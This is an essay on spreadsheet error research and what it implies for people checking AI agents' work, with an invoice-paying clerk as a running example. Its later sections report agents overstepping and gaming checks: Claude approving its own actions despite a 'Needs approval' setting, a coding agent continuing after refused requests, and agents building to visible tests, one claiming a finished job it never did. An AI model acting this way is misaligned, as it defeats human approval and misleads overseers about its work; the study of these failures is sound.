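People can also mistake a tidy appearance for accuracy. In a 1996 study by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson, which Panko describes, people had substantially more confidence in a long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in ones that were short, poorly formatted or both, although longer spreadsheets normally contain more errors. Panko suggests that people may stop evaluating a spreadsheet when it looks professional and is too big to check easily. AI systems produce long, neatly formatted documents with little effort, so appearance is probably an even worse guide to the quality of an agent's work.

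Panko also offers a more speculative explanation. Testing is slow and unpleasant, and people who don't want to do it may persuade themselves that it isn't necessary. Builders who skip it finish sooner, and usually nothing bad happens straight away, so they have little reason to test next time.

### What bridge players learn and blackjack dealers don't

Experience alone does not make people good judges of their own accuracy. Panko cites a 1986 study by Wagenaar and Keren, who found that expert bridge players were well calibrated. They also found that blackjack dealers were no better calibrated at blackjack than people who weren't dealers, even though the dealers had seen a huge number of hands.

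The difference seems to lie in what each group does with the results. Bridge players find out after every hand whether they judged it correctly, and they go over it in detail. Blackjack dealers only have to deal and don't need to think about why a hand turned out as it did. In a 1992 review of experts in many occupations, Shanteau similarly found that those who were well calibrated received consistent, detailed feedback on their errors.

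Feedback can also reduce overconfidence fairly quickly. In one laboratory study, people who learned after each question whether their answer was right became less overconfident over a long series of questions. In another, people lost their overconfidence after feedback on just five problems that were harder than they looked.

Spreadsheet builders are more like the dealers. They may build hundreds of spreadsheets, but they rarely test them, so they don't learn how many were wrong. Professional programmers learn about their errors when their companies inspect code, because inspectors report the errors they find. Panko argues that these reports also give programmers a reason to keep testing.

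The clerk's position is somewhere in between. Some errors will lead to complaints, for instance from a supplier whose payment is late. Others may never be reported, since a supplier who is overpaid has less reason to call. As with the deposits, a trial of twenty invoices can easily miss such errors. The clerk could therefore get regular feedback and still think too highly of the agent.

### Can a warning replace feedback?

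Panko's warning was an easy substitute for feedback because it told students about other people's errors instead of their own. Two of the 27 students without the warning (7%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with seven of the 28 who read it (25%). Counting each spreadsheet separately, 31% were correct without the warning and 43% with it.

This result is encouraging for a measure that takes almost no effort, but it rests on a difference of five students. The paper's text gives the significance level as 0.40, which would mean that chance could easily explain the result. This is apparently a misprint, because a table gives 0.040, which fits the reported test statistic. The 0.040 comes from a test only of whether the warning helped. A test that also allowed for harm would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the wall task alone, the warning made little difference.

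The warning had a clearer effect on confidence. Before starting, the students who read it put their chance of error at 56% on average, and 57% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Their estimate was this accurate mainly because Panko had given them figures to work from. By the time they finished building, their average estimate had fallen to 43%. A warning given only before the work begins may therefore wear off by the time the builder has to decide whether to test.

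The experiment did not measure whether the warning made students more likely to test their work. The students in both experiments came from one business school, took part for extra credit, and had little experience of building spreadsheets at work. In the first experiment, students who worked alone thought they were less likely than others to have made an error, but in the second they thought they were more likely. The exact figures may therefore not apply to office workers, though Brown and Gould's professionals were also overconfident.

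### What people who build with AI report

AI could lower or raise a builder's confidence. A builder who doesn't write the code or formulas has less reason to be proud of them, and most people have heard that AI makes mistakes. But the builder also no longer struggles with the difficult parts. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that quick, fluent AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially beginners.

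The best comparison of non-engineers with professionals is a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), *From Prompting to Verification*. They recruited 162 people who practised vibe coding, with 54 in each of three groups: non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and their answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about quality.

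The groups differed more in how they checked and debugged AI-generated code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it before using it. The only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers also typically agreed that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the AI's code, while professionals typically disagreed.

Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception-action gap, meaning that people at all levels know about the risks but differ in their ability to deal with them. The gap did not appear on every question. All three groups typically disagreed that they ran code without checking it first, and agreed that they tested or reviewed code carefully. People may also mean different things by "checking", since a professional might read the code while a non-developer might just click through the app.

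Practice in coding without AI may matter more than being a professional. A further analysis took account of how much vibe coding people did, how long they had been doing it and how many hours a week they wrote code without AI. Hours of coding without AI predicted how often people checked, but the group they belonged to no longer did. This fits the idea that people learn to check by dealing with their own errors, but the survey can't show that coding without AI causes people to check more. It was also too small to rule out a sizeable remaining difference between professionals and non-developers.

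Another possible reason is that the groups used vibe coding for different things. Only 28% of non-developers used it for work, compared with 69% of professionals, and hobby projects need less checking. An accounts clerk might be more careful than the non-developers in the survey because the payments are real.

The survey measures what people say they do. Nobody asked participants how likely their own code was to be wrong, or tested the code, so the survey doesn't measure how well their confidence matched the quality of their work. Fawzy and colleagues note that no study had directly measured how the gap between confidence and quality varies with experience in AI-assisted coding.

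An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), suggests that people check less often. It collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, articles and other informal sources. Of the 132 accounts that dealt with checking, 36% described skipping it, 29% testing or editing by hand, 18% trusting the code uncritically and 10% leaving the checks to the AI.

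These are shares of accounts, so they don't show what share of builders skip checks. Some accounts came from writers commenting on other people's habits. The selection rules also favoured accounts of careless work, because the review treated minimal testing as a sign of vibe coding and excluded experienced developers who checked everything. A more useful finding is that 64% of the 132 accounts of what vibe coding was like described fast, almost effortless progress. When an app works within minutes, its builder can become confident in it before anyone has tried an unusual case.

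Spreadsheet users were also generally aware of errors, but people can believe that spreadsheets in general are risky and still trust their own. Powell and colleagues cite a study by Caulkins and colleagues in which 25 of 44 managers agreed that spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions. In a study by Nardi and Miller, spreadsheet users said they put considerable effort into finding errors, but the researchers did not audit the spreadsheets to see whether this had worked.

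### Are people overconfident about AI's answers?

Several experiments have compared the confidence of people using AI with their actual results. Most found some overconfidence, but they don't show whether AI makes it worse, and none of the experiments involved building an agent.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than would be expected without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Knowing more about AI did not make people better judges of their results. The version published in October 2025 covers two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom used AI, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessments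 to give participants a reason to estimate carefully.

*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the problem. The share of ChatGPT users who believed their answer was correct exceeded the share of correct answers by 9.5 percentage points on the first problem, 12.8 on the second and 21.5 on the third. This looks like the hard-easy effect, but the figures compare the confidence of ChatGPT users with the accuracy of everyone who tried the problem. If ChatGPT users did better than the rest, they were less overconfident than these figures suggest.

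An AI's explanation can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, but the explanation only made them more confident. Agents often explain what they did, and a clerk who reads a sensible reason for each payment may feel reassured without having checked anything.

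Trusting an AI too much leads people to accept bad advice, but trusting it too little was also a problem in that experiment. Participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting all its answers. Those who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to an AI answer that conflicted with their own. Overconfidence in themselves can therefore lead people to reject good advice from an AI.

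*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that using AI doesn't make people overestimate themselves in every situation. In this experiment, 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI, predicted how many of six test items they would solve. On average, all five groups did better than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 items and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Predicting your own test score is different from judging whether an AI's work is correct, so these results don't contradict the other studies.

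Users who build agents are probably about as overconfident as spreadsheet builders, because they get similarly little feedback. There isn't enough evidence to say whether builders who use AI are more overconfident or less.

Making builders more doubtful would solve only part of the problem. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed AI-generated data analyses to ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best at finding them would receive a bonus. The participants still missed serious flaws, and some said they were satisfied with the AI's work. Virk and Liu conclude that overconfidence can't explain this, given the warning and the bonus.

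Many of the flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. In one task, the AI looked for the best way to increase sales but considered only values that the company had already tried, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than before. All ten participants missed this, although raising the advertising budget is an obvious idea in marketing. Virk and Liu think that people had trouble applying what they knew about their own field to an unfamiliar technical method. The study was small and used an older model, Llama 3.1. However, the researchers had corrected the AI's explanations by hand where necessary, so poor explanations were not the reason participants missed the flaws. The clerk might do better, because invoices and payments are much more familiar than a statistical analysis.

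## How many mistakes does checking catch?

People who check a spreadsheet find about 60% of its errors on average, and a team of three finds a little over 80%. There is no such average for agents yet. The studies that come closest suggest that people take a long time to find an agent's mistakes and approve too many of its requests, and that an AI checker also misses errors.

### Checking a spreadsheet alone

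The 60% comes from nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, which Panko combined. He also collected results for other kinds of checking.

| What people checked | Who checked it | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Text with simple spelling errors | One reader | 81% |
| Text with more complex spelling errors | One reader | 66% |
| Program code | One inspector | 20% to 40% |
| Program code | A team | 60% to 80% |
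| Spreadsheets, nine experiments | Participants in all nine | 60% |
| Spreadsheets, one experiment by Panko | One person | 63% |
| Spreadsheets, the same experiment | A team of three | 83% |

People get only 1% to 5% of simple actions wrong, so they are far better at avoiding errors than at finding them afterwards.

Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 60% of them found even the simplest one. Half of the errors were each missed by more than 60% of the developers, three were missed by more than 90%, and nobody found all 14. They therefore did worse than the 60% average, which evidently depends on how hard the errors are.

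Experience seems to help less with finding errors than with avoiding them. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users checked faster than others but found no more errors.

Checking that catches about 60% of errors is useful but misses many. The median faulty workbook in Powell's audit had seven separate errors. Someone with a 63% chance of finding each error would typically find four or five of them, and would find all seven only about 4% of the time (0.63⁷).

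### Why three checkers find less than they should

Software companies inspect code in teams because they know that one person misses so much. Their method is based on one Fagan published in 1976. The team first meets and goes through the code line by line, so everyone understands what each part is for. The inspectors then study the code separately. Originally, they did this only to understand it better, and searched for errors together at a second meeting. Over time, it became more common to find most of the errors while working separately. Afterwards, the inspectors pool their reports, decide which describe real errors, and rate how serious each error is. They do not discuss how to fix the errors, but someone later confirms that the code's author has fixed them.

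Inspectors find fewer errors if they cover more than about 100 lines an hour, and their attention drops sharply after about an hour. A team can therefore inspect only one part of a program at a time.

Panko tested the method on spreadsheets. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and teams of three found 83%. If the three members had found errors independently, a team would have missed about 5% of them (0.37³). The actual teams missed 17%, more than three times as many.

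The most likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each checker finds 80% of the easy errors, which make up three quarters of the total, and 12% of the hard ones. Each person then finds 63% overall. Three people together find 99% of the easy errors but only 32% of the hard ones, or 82% overall, almost exactly what the teams achieved. These numbers are invented to fit the result, and the teams may also have missed errors for other reasons, such as rejecting one that a member had correctly reported. But the example is consistent with Panko's observation that teams improved most on the errors that were hardest to find.

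*Teaching Spreadsheet Development Using Peer Audit and Self-Audit Methods for Reducing Errors* (Chadwick and Sue, 2008) describes a course in which students audited each other's spreadsheets. When the class listed the pros and cons, one student wrote that peers have similar skills but "may make same mistakes". A colleague from the accounts clerk's department would share the clerk's knowledge of suppliers, but might also miss the same mistakes.

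Separate checkers can also help estimate how many errors are left. If one person finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same ones, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. For example, if the second person found 80% of the first person's errors, they probably found about 80% of all the errors. Panko regrets that none of the field audits of spreadsheets did this, but the estimate would probably have been too low. With 100 errors of the mixed difficulty described above, two checkers would each find 63 and have 48 in common, which gives an estimate of 83.

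Team inspection takes a lot of time. If a formula takes as long to inspect as a line of code, each inspector would need one to two hours, plus meetings, to check the 105 to 193 unique formulas in Powell's median workbook. Panko expects thorough testing to take 20% to 40% of development time, and says developers in one unpublished study typically thought that much testing would be crazy.

### Auditing software

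Auditing programs, which flag irregular formulas, are cheaper than human inspection. In Anderson's study, the programs found 27% of the planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko later had seven testers use such programs on spreadsheets with errors that developers had made naturally, and the testers found far fewer errors than the spreadsheets contained. They might have done somewhat better if they had used the programs' mapping functions, which show the pattern of formulas across a sheet.

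The programs miss a lot, as might be expected. They can spot one formula that breaks a pattern, but not a wrong tax rule that someone has copied across all twelve months, because the pattern is then regular. They are still worth running because they are quick and consistent.

### Trying an agent on examples

The builder of an agent can test it on examples, read a record of what it did, approve its actions one by one, or ask another AI to check it. The clerk in the invoice example relied mainly on testing it on twenty invoices.

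Even if the clerk had tried the finished agent on twenty new invoices and found no mistakes, the trial would have ruled out only very unreliable agents. An agent that mishandles 14% of invoices would pass such a trial about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05), and at 400 invoices a month it would mishandle about 56 of them.

Larger trials are more likely to include a rare case, but the odds improve slowly. In the earlier example, 3% of the invoices came from suppliers who had already received a deposit. The clerk would need to test about 99 randomly chosen invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one such invoice. A single invoice from one of those suppliers would test the same case, but only if the clerk thought of choosing it.

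A trial also needs correct answers to compare the results with. Chadwick and Sue gave their student auditors a sheet that told them to change three exchange rates and see whether a total became 4,773.99. A student could do this without understanding any of the formulas, because the lecturers had worked out the answer beforehand. The clerk has no such sheet and must decide what the agent should have done with each invoice. If the clerk has forgotten about deposits, a wrong payment will look right even when the trial includes an invoice with a deposit.

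### Reading what an agent did

Many agents keep a log or recording of their actions. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) asked six people from a large company to examine recordings of an agent failing at web tasks such as searching for flights. All six used AI daily and knew that every run contained a failure.

Participants took about 15 minutes to find the faults in three runs, or five minutes per run, although the agent typically finished such tasks in under three minutes. Most of the faults were small but decisive, such as a filter that the agent had not applied. Even after this review, the participants were unsure what had caused some of the failures. They then spent about 15 more minutes correcting the agent's instructions, which raised its success rate from 68% to about 73%.

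The study used GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer agent would fail less often. But its failures would not necessarily be easier to find, and the clerk would not know which runs to check. Reviewing all 400 invoices at five minutes each would take 33 hours a month. That would save no time over a manual process that also took five minutes per invoice.

Better presentation of an agent's work may help. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, asked 15 people to build data-analysis programs with an agent, for example to predict which customers would cancel a subscription. Five people saw the agent's raw logs, five saw summaries with warnings about suspicious steps, and five used MUSE, which also let them ask about a step or have the agent repair it. Each person had two tasks. The two groups with warnings each succeeded in nine of ten attempts, compared with five of ten for the group with raw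 logs.

This looks like a large benefit, but the sample was small, and two people accounted for four of the five failures with raw logs. All five of those failures also lasted the full 30 minutes allowed, so people may have failed because dense logs slowed them down rather than because they overlooked mistakes in finished work.

Participants received seven or eight warnings each on average. MUSE users fixed 2.8 of these and the other group fixed 0.8, yet both groups succeeded equally often, so many of the warnings were probably not about serious problems. Participants mostly acted on warnings that came with a clear technical fix. They tended to leave those that required knowledge of the subject, such as what a column in the data meant, although unchecked assumptions about the data were the most common reason for a warning. A clerk who knows the invoices might do better than these participants,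 who were working with unfamiliar data.

### Approving actions

Of these checks, only approval can stop a mistake before it does harm. It works only if the person reads the request and can tell whether it is right.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about requests from AI agents to change files, run commands or use data. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

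About three quarters of people said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain wider access. That is sensible, but every payment the clerk's agent makes is consequential, and after a few hundred correct ones the next would look routine.

These are self-reports, which probably make people look better than they are. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. That figure doesn't show how many requests people read, and it would be about right if 93% of the requests were harmless. A study by Yan, which they also cite, comes closer to measuring a detection rate. In a simulation, 113 people supervised a day of an agent's actions, and participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less than asking them to approve each action.

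In another experiment, people made poor permission decisions even when warned. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with other services. Every question came with a warning that the assistant might ask for data it did not need, and a quarter of the questions included such data. No participant made the right decision about every item, and only 19% were right about at least 90% of them.

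Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed an item, they shared it 78% of the time. They also shared 38% of the items they had correctly recognised as unnecessary. Some may have seen no harm in this, since participants were more careful with sensitive data such as social security numbers. Wu and colleagues trained a model that predicted people's decisions with 85% accuracy. Such a model could spare users many requests, but if it learns from people who share too much, it will tend to share too much as well.

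An agent may also skip the approval step its builder asked for. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude sometimes approved its own actions under a setting called "Needs approval". In one case it created a draft e-mail without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it.

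In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a user who had given a session access to a folder could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the access, but reopening the old one restored it. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action covered by a permission. The researchers found no way to set permissions in agent mode, where ChatGPT controlled a remote browser. The companies may have changed these products since. A builder can check by giving an agent a harmless task that should need approval and seeing whether a request appears.

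Refusing a request may not prevent the refused action either. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

### Can an AI do the checking?

An AI can read every line of an app or every entry in a log without getting bored. Vir and colleagues tested how well three AI models find faults in apps, and compared them with FlowCheck, their program for checking fixed rules. A FlowCheck user clicks on parts of the app to state a rule, for example that pressing the "Apply" button must change the displayed total. The program then examines the code to see whether the rule always holds.

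The researchers wrote 14 to 21 rules for each of four small apps modelled on well-known ones such as Amazon and Airbnb. An AI agent then planted 30 faults that broke some of the rules. FlowCheck found all 30 without any false alarms. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 26 when it had a list of the app's features and of awkward cases to look for. Most other combinations of model and prompt did much worse.

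The models were good at finding faults within a few lines of code. They often missed faults that appeared only under one condition or that arose between two parts of the app. In one example, applying a promotional code reset a figure that the checkout page needed later. Sometimes a model found a fault but dismissed it. For instance, one found that some products had no quantity limit but classed this as probably intentional.

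The comparison favours FlowCheck, because the faults broke rules it already had. Its perfect score shows that it applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't show that it would find every fault in a real app. The researchers estimate that its rules can fully express only 48% of the natural failures in their earlier study. FlowCheck checks which data a result comes from but not whether the arithmetic is right, so it would probably miss a mistake like the wrongly calculated shop discount that DAPLab found.

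The figure of 26 out of 30 is also rough, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. Claude Opus 4.7 is now several releases old, and current models probably find more. A newer model would still have to judge whether a missing limit is a mistake or a choice, and the code often doesn't show which.

Models can help write the rules. When they did so for the Amazon-like app, Claude found six of the app's seven faults instead of five, and DeepSeek V3 found five instead of three. Many of the rules contained technical errors that made them unusable, but nearly all made sense as descriptions of what the app should do. A builder could read such a list and cross out the wrong rules, which is easier than reading code.

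An AI can also judge whether another agent has finished its task. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and found that it agreed with a person on 78% of the 45 verdicts they compared. The published figures imply that the person counted 16 of the 45 runs as failures, and that GPT-4o caught 12 of them (75%) but also rejected 6 of the 29 successful runs. With only 16 failures, the true detection rate could be well above or below 75%.

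Their experiments also show that agents can notice a mistake and still fail to correct it. Agents with a general plan succeeded in 48.6% of runs on fifteen web tasks. With added checks before and after important steps, and up to three new attempts when a check failed, the rate was 50.1%. It rose to 70.1% only when the agents also had instructions for recovering from each kind of failure. Without those instructions, they tended to repeat the same mistake. The AI judge scored all of these runs, so the rates are approximate.

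### When the AI can see the test

Builders often ask an AI to keep working until its result passes a test. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied how this affects the result. They asked two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a component that programmers could reuse in other software. A set of 222 tests checked how the table behaved in a demonstration app. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked and see each test's name and whether it passed.

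Without the tests, the agents built real components that passed 148 to 189 of them. In the 11 runs where the agents used the tests, every result passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, at least one important function, such as sorting, ran on code the agent had written directly into the demonstration app. The reusable component that Ma and colleagues had asked for either lacked the function or contained an unused version of it. In one run the agent built no component at all but reported that it had finished the job.

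Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused code, which left the test scores unchanged. The agents had met the part of the request that the tests covered, although in half of the 12 runs the instructions said that the tests were an aid and not the goal. They had not cheated in the usual sense, because the tests were fair and the table behaved as it should.

The study covers two agents and one programming task, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but the clerk could run into something similar. If the clerk gives an AI the twenty trial invoices and asks it to improve the agent until the agent gets them all right, the AI might add instructions that work only for those twenty. Keeping some of the invoices back for a final trial would reveal this.

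### How professional developers supervise agents

Professional developers combine several of these checks. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with coding agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 were planning something new, and all 11 wrote the plan themselves or revised the agent's draft. They then gave the agent small, specific jobs. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time.

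How developers checked the agent's work depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine worked on tasks in their own field, and all carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead, and did not necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions and the program's behaviour instead, and two of them stopped it from installing extra software.

The clerk is an expert on invoices but knows little about software. Like the nine developers, the clerk can review the substance of the work, by comparing a payment with its invoice and order. But the clerk probably can't judge whether the agent's connections are secure. If so, the clerk is in the same position as the other three, but lacks their general experience of how software fails.

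The study describes how developers work but does not measure how many errors they catch. The survey drew on people active in AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so other developers may supervise their agents differently. People who inspect code alone find only 20% to 40% of its errors, which suggests that even a developer who reads every change will miss many.

### Why omissions are the hardest to find

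Panko notes that people rarely detect omissions, especially when the person who made the error had misunderstood the situation. As in the field audits, a checker can't inspect what was left out.

The deposit that the clerk forgot shows how an omission can pass every check. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $5,000 after already receiving a $1,000 deposit. A trial of twenty invoices has a 54% chance of including no such case. The log shows that the agent matched the invoice to its order and scheduled the full amount, as instructed. The approval request also looks correct, because the payment matches the invoice. Fixed rules help only if one of them covers deposits, and another AI that sees only the instructions and the invoice has no evidence of a mistake.

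Each of these checks is better at finding a different kind of mistake. Trials reveal frequent errors, logs show steps that failed or never happened, approval can stop an action that is obviously out of place, and fixed rules catch later changes that break something the builder had already thought of. All of them compare the agent's work with the builder's idea of the task or with material the builder supplied.

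A person who knows the work but did not build the agent has a better chance of finding the omission, particularly if they list what the agent should do and only then read its instructions. Even that person may not know about deposits. The supplier's statement of account would show the overpayment, because the supplier recorded the deposit independently of the clerk's instructions.

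## Which errors do damage, and how do they come to light?

The damage an error does depends on what it changes and how long it lasts. Many spreadsheet errors change nothing that matters, but a few have cost millions. Some lasted for years, until someone compared the spreadsheet with information that its builder had not supplied. A supplier's statement would expose the clerk's forgotten deposits in the same way, but only if somebody read it, and by then the agent might have been overpaying for months.

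### How much errors change the results

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) corrected the errors in 25 workbooks and recorded how much the results changed. Powell's earlier audit of 50 workbooks had counted errors but not measured their effects. The 25 workbooks came from volunteers at two consulting companies, a financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college, five from each. Two researchers audited each workbook separately and combined their lists. They then discussed every suspicious formula with the person who had built the workbook, which had not been possible in the earlier audit.

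The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 proved to be errors. (The paper gives 177 at one point, which is a misprint.) Correcting 47 of the errors changed no results, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. The other 70 errors each changed a result. The researchers could calculate the percentage change for 66 of them, and it was under 10% in 47 cases and over 100% in four. The largest error in money terms was about $110 million.

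The clerk's agent could have the same kind of harmless error. If it identifies suppliers by name instead of account number, it will pay the right ones until the company starts buying from a second firm with the same name. Powell and colleagues measured each error only once, using the numbers in the workbook at the time, so some of the 47 may have done harm later.

Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors, five had only errors that changed no results, and 11 had an error that changed a result. In nine of those 11, or 36% of the sample, at least one result was off by 5% or more. The Coopers and Lybrand auditors used the same 5% threshold and reported that 91% of their 23 spreadsheets exceeded it. They spent several days on each spreadsheet, so they may have found more errors. Powell's volunteers also chose which workbook to submit and may have picked a good one. With samples this small, neither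 figure is precise, and the true share for business spreadsheets could lie anywhere between them.

Error counts also varied greatly within one organisation. Two of the college's workbooks contained 66 of the 117 errors, while two others had none. One small consulting company, which had highly educated staff and a demanding culture, submitted five well-designed, well-documented workbooks with no errors. Its record shows that people can build reliable spreadsheets, although most evidently don't.

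Powell and colleagues suggest that so many of the remaining errors are harmless because builders watch the results they care about and correct the mistakes there. Several builders already knew that a formula wasn't quite right but had left it alone because the answer was correct or close enough. If this explanation is right, a smaller share of the errors in the clerk's agent is likely to be harmless than of those in a workbook. A workbook may contain whole sheets that nobody uses any more, where an error does no harm. The agent has few such places, because each of its decisions about an invoice leads to a payment or a delay.

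### Important spreadsheets are not always better

The best workbooks in the study were not the ones with the most at stake. One nearly perfect workbook planned the daily shifts of nurses and doctors at a medical practice. At worst, an error would have given somebody adjacent shifts or too many days in a row, and the staff would almost certainly have noticed. By contrast, workbooks that calculated tax liabilities in the billions at a major financial firm were extremely complicated and prone to errors.

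This was only an impression, since Powell and colleagues did not measure how much was at stake in each workbook. A survey by the same group gave some evidence that companies put more effort into risky spreadsheets. Both could be true. Calculating taxes for many states is much harder than planning shifts, so a company may make more errors in its tax spreadsheet even if it puts more effort into it.

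Interviews with managers suggest other reasons. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, government and non-profit organisations. At least eight described situations where important spreadsheets received less review than ordinary ones. Senior executives worked alone on one-off analyses for big decisions, few people were allowed to see confidential spreadsheets, and urgent decisions left little time for formal review.

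All three reasons could apply to agents. An agent that handles salaries needs more checking than one that books meeting rooms, but fewer colleagues have permission to look at its work.

### When a wrong number becomes a wrong decision

All but one of the 45 people had come across spreadsheet errors, and most could describe a case where errors led directly to a loss or a bad decision. A large non-profit organisation had relied for several years on a faulty worksheet for calculating returns on investment, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. An analyst described finding a mistake worth several million dollars on the night of a board presentation, by "dumb, blind luck". A formula pointed to an empty cell, which left out a large part of the analysis, but the result had seemed reasonable to everyone who looked at it.

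Still, no interviewee suggested that bad decisions were nearly as common as faulty spreadsheets. Of the 19 who were not strongly concerned about errors, nine did not use spreadsheets for important decisions. The other ten did, but saw no major threat to those decisions. Some interviewees argued that a spreadsheet only informs a decision, and that an experienced manager weighs it against other evidence, notices if a result is wildly wrong, and won't make a badly wrong decision because of a small error.

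The argument is reasonable, but interviews are a poor way to test it because managers can only report errors they know about. Someone who made a bad decision and never traced it to a spreadsheet would honestly say that errors had done no harm. Caulkins and colleagues also recruited people mainly through personal contacts, who may not be typical. Six years later, *From Good Practices to Effective Policies for Preventing Errors in Spreadsheets* (2011) repeated the conclusion of Powell's literature review that the economic impact of spreadsheet errors was largely unknown.

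A manager's judgement gives no protection when a spreadsheet's output is used automatically, for example to generate bills. At a health insurer in the study, the units for prescription pills changed in a database but not in the spreadsheet that drew on it, so automatic reimbursements were too high. This is the closest case to the clerk's agent, because the fault arose from a change in the data and the insurer paid without anyone deciding to.

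### What 121 public failures have in common

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) keeps an archive of publicly reported spreadsheet failures. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, sorted 121 of them, from 1995 to 2026, into twelve categories. The table combines the last four categories.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula or logic | 35 |
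| Wrong data typed in | 19 |
| Mistake in copying, moving or sorting data | 17 |
| Hidden data in a shared file | 12 |
| Poor management of the spreadsheet, such as no control over versions | 10 |
| Software limits or automatic conversions, such as gene names turning into dates | 6 |
| Wrong or unredacted file shared | 3 |
| Spreadsheet used to attack a computer | 1 |
| Fraud, poor design, broken links or unknown cause | 18 |

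The 71 cases in the first three categories are ordinary mistakes of the kind that experiments and audits also find. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign, which turned a loss of $1.3 billion into a gain, and the fund had to take back a dividend it had promised its shareholders. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because of one wrong date. A mistake can also be expensive because nobody can undo it. In 2003 a cut-and-paste slip misaligned the power company TransAlta's bids for contracts, and because the bids were binding, the company lost $24 million.

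The next five categories account for 32 cases that did not require a wrong calculation. In the most serious, from 2022, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants to a resettlement scheme. The government then ran a secret programme to resettle those it judged to be in danger, at a reported cost of between hundreds of millions and billions of pounds. An auditor looking for wrong formulas could have passed this file. The vibe-coded apps that leave company data open to anyone are similar in this respect.

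Depending on the passage, the paper reports five or six cases of fraud, two or three of broken links, and three or five with no identifiable cause. It also reports that the archive had 129 entries and that ten were set aside, which would leave 119. These differences are too small to affect the main result.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. A failure enters the archive only if someone discovers it, traces it to a spreadsheet and makes it public. A company that corrects a figure before sending it out has no reason to tell a newspaper. The archive therefore can't show what share of spreadsheet errors do damage, or whether wrong formulas really cause three times as many failures as hidden data.

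Trends in the archive are also doubtful. It contains four hidden-data cases from before 2020 and eight since. But 28 of the 129 entries came from a later search that covered only mid-2024 to 2026, so recent failures were more likely to be included.

Thorne and Collins argue that whether an error becomes a disaster depends more on the importance of the decisions based on the spreadsheet than on the size of the error. For example, they compare Conviviality, a British drinks company, with Snyder County in Pennsylvania. In 2018 an arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, which was already fragile. Snyder County made a similar kind of error in 2015, but as a result it discovered about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

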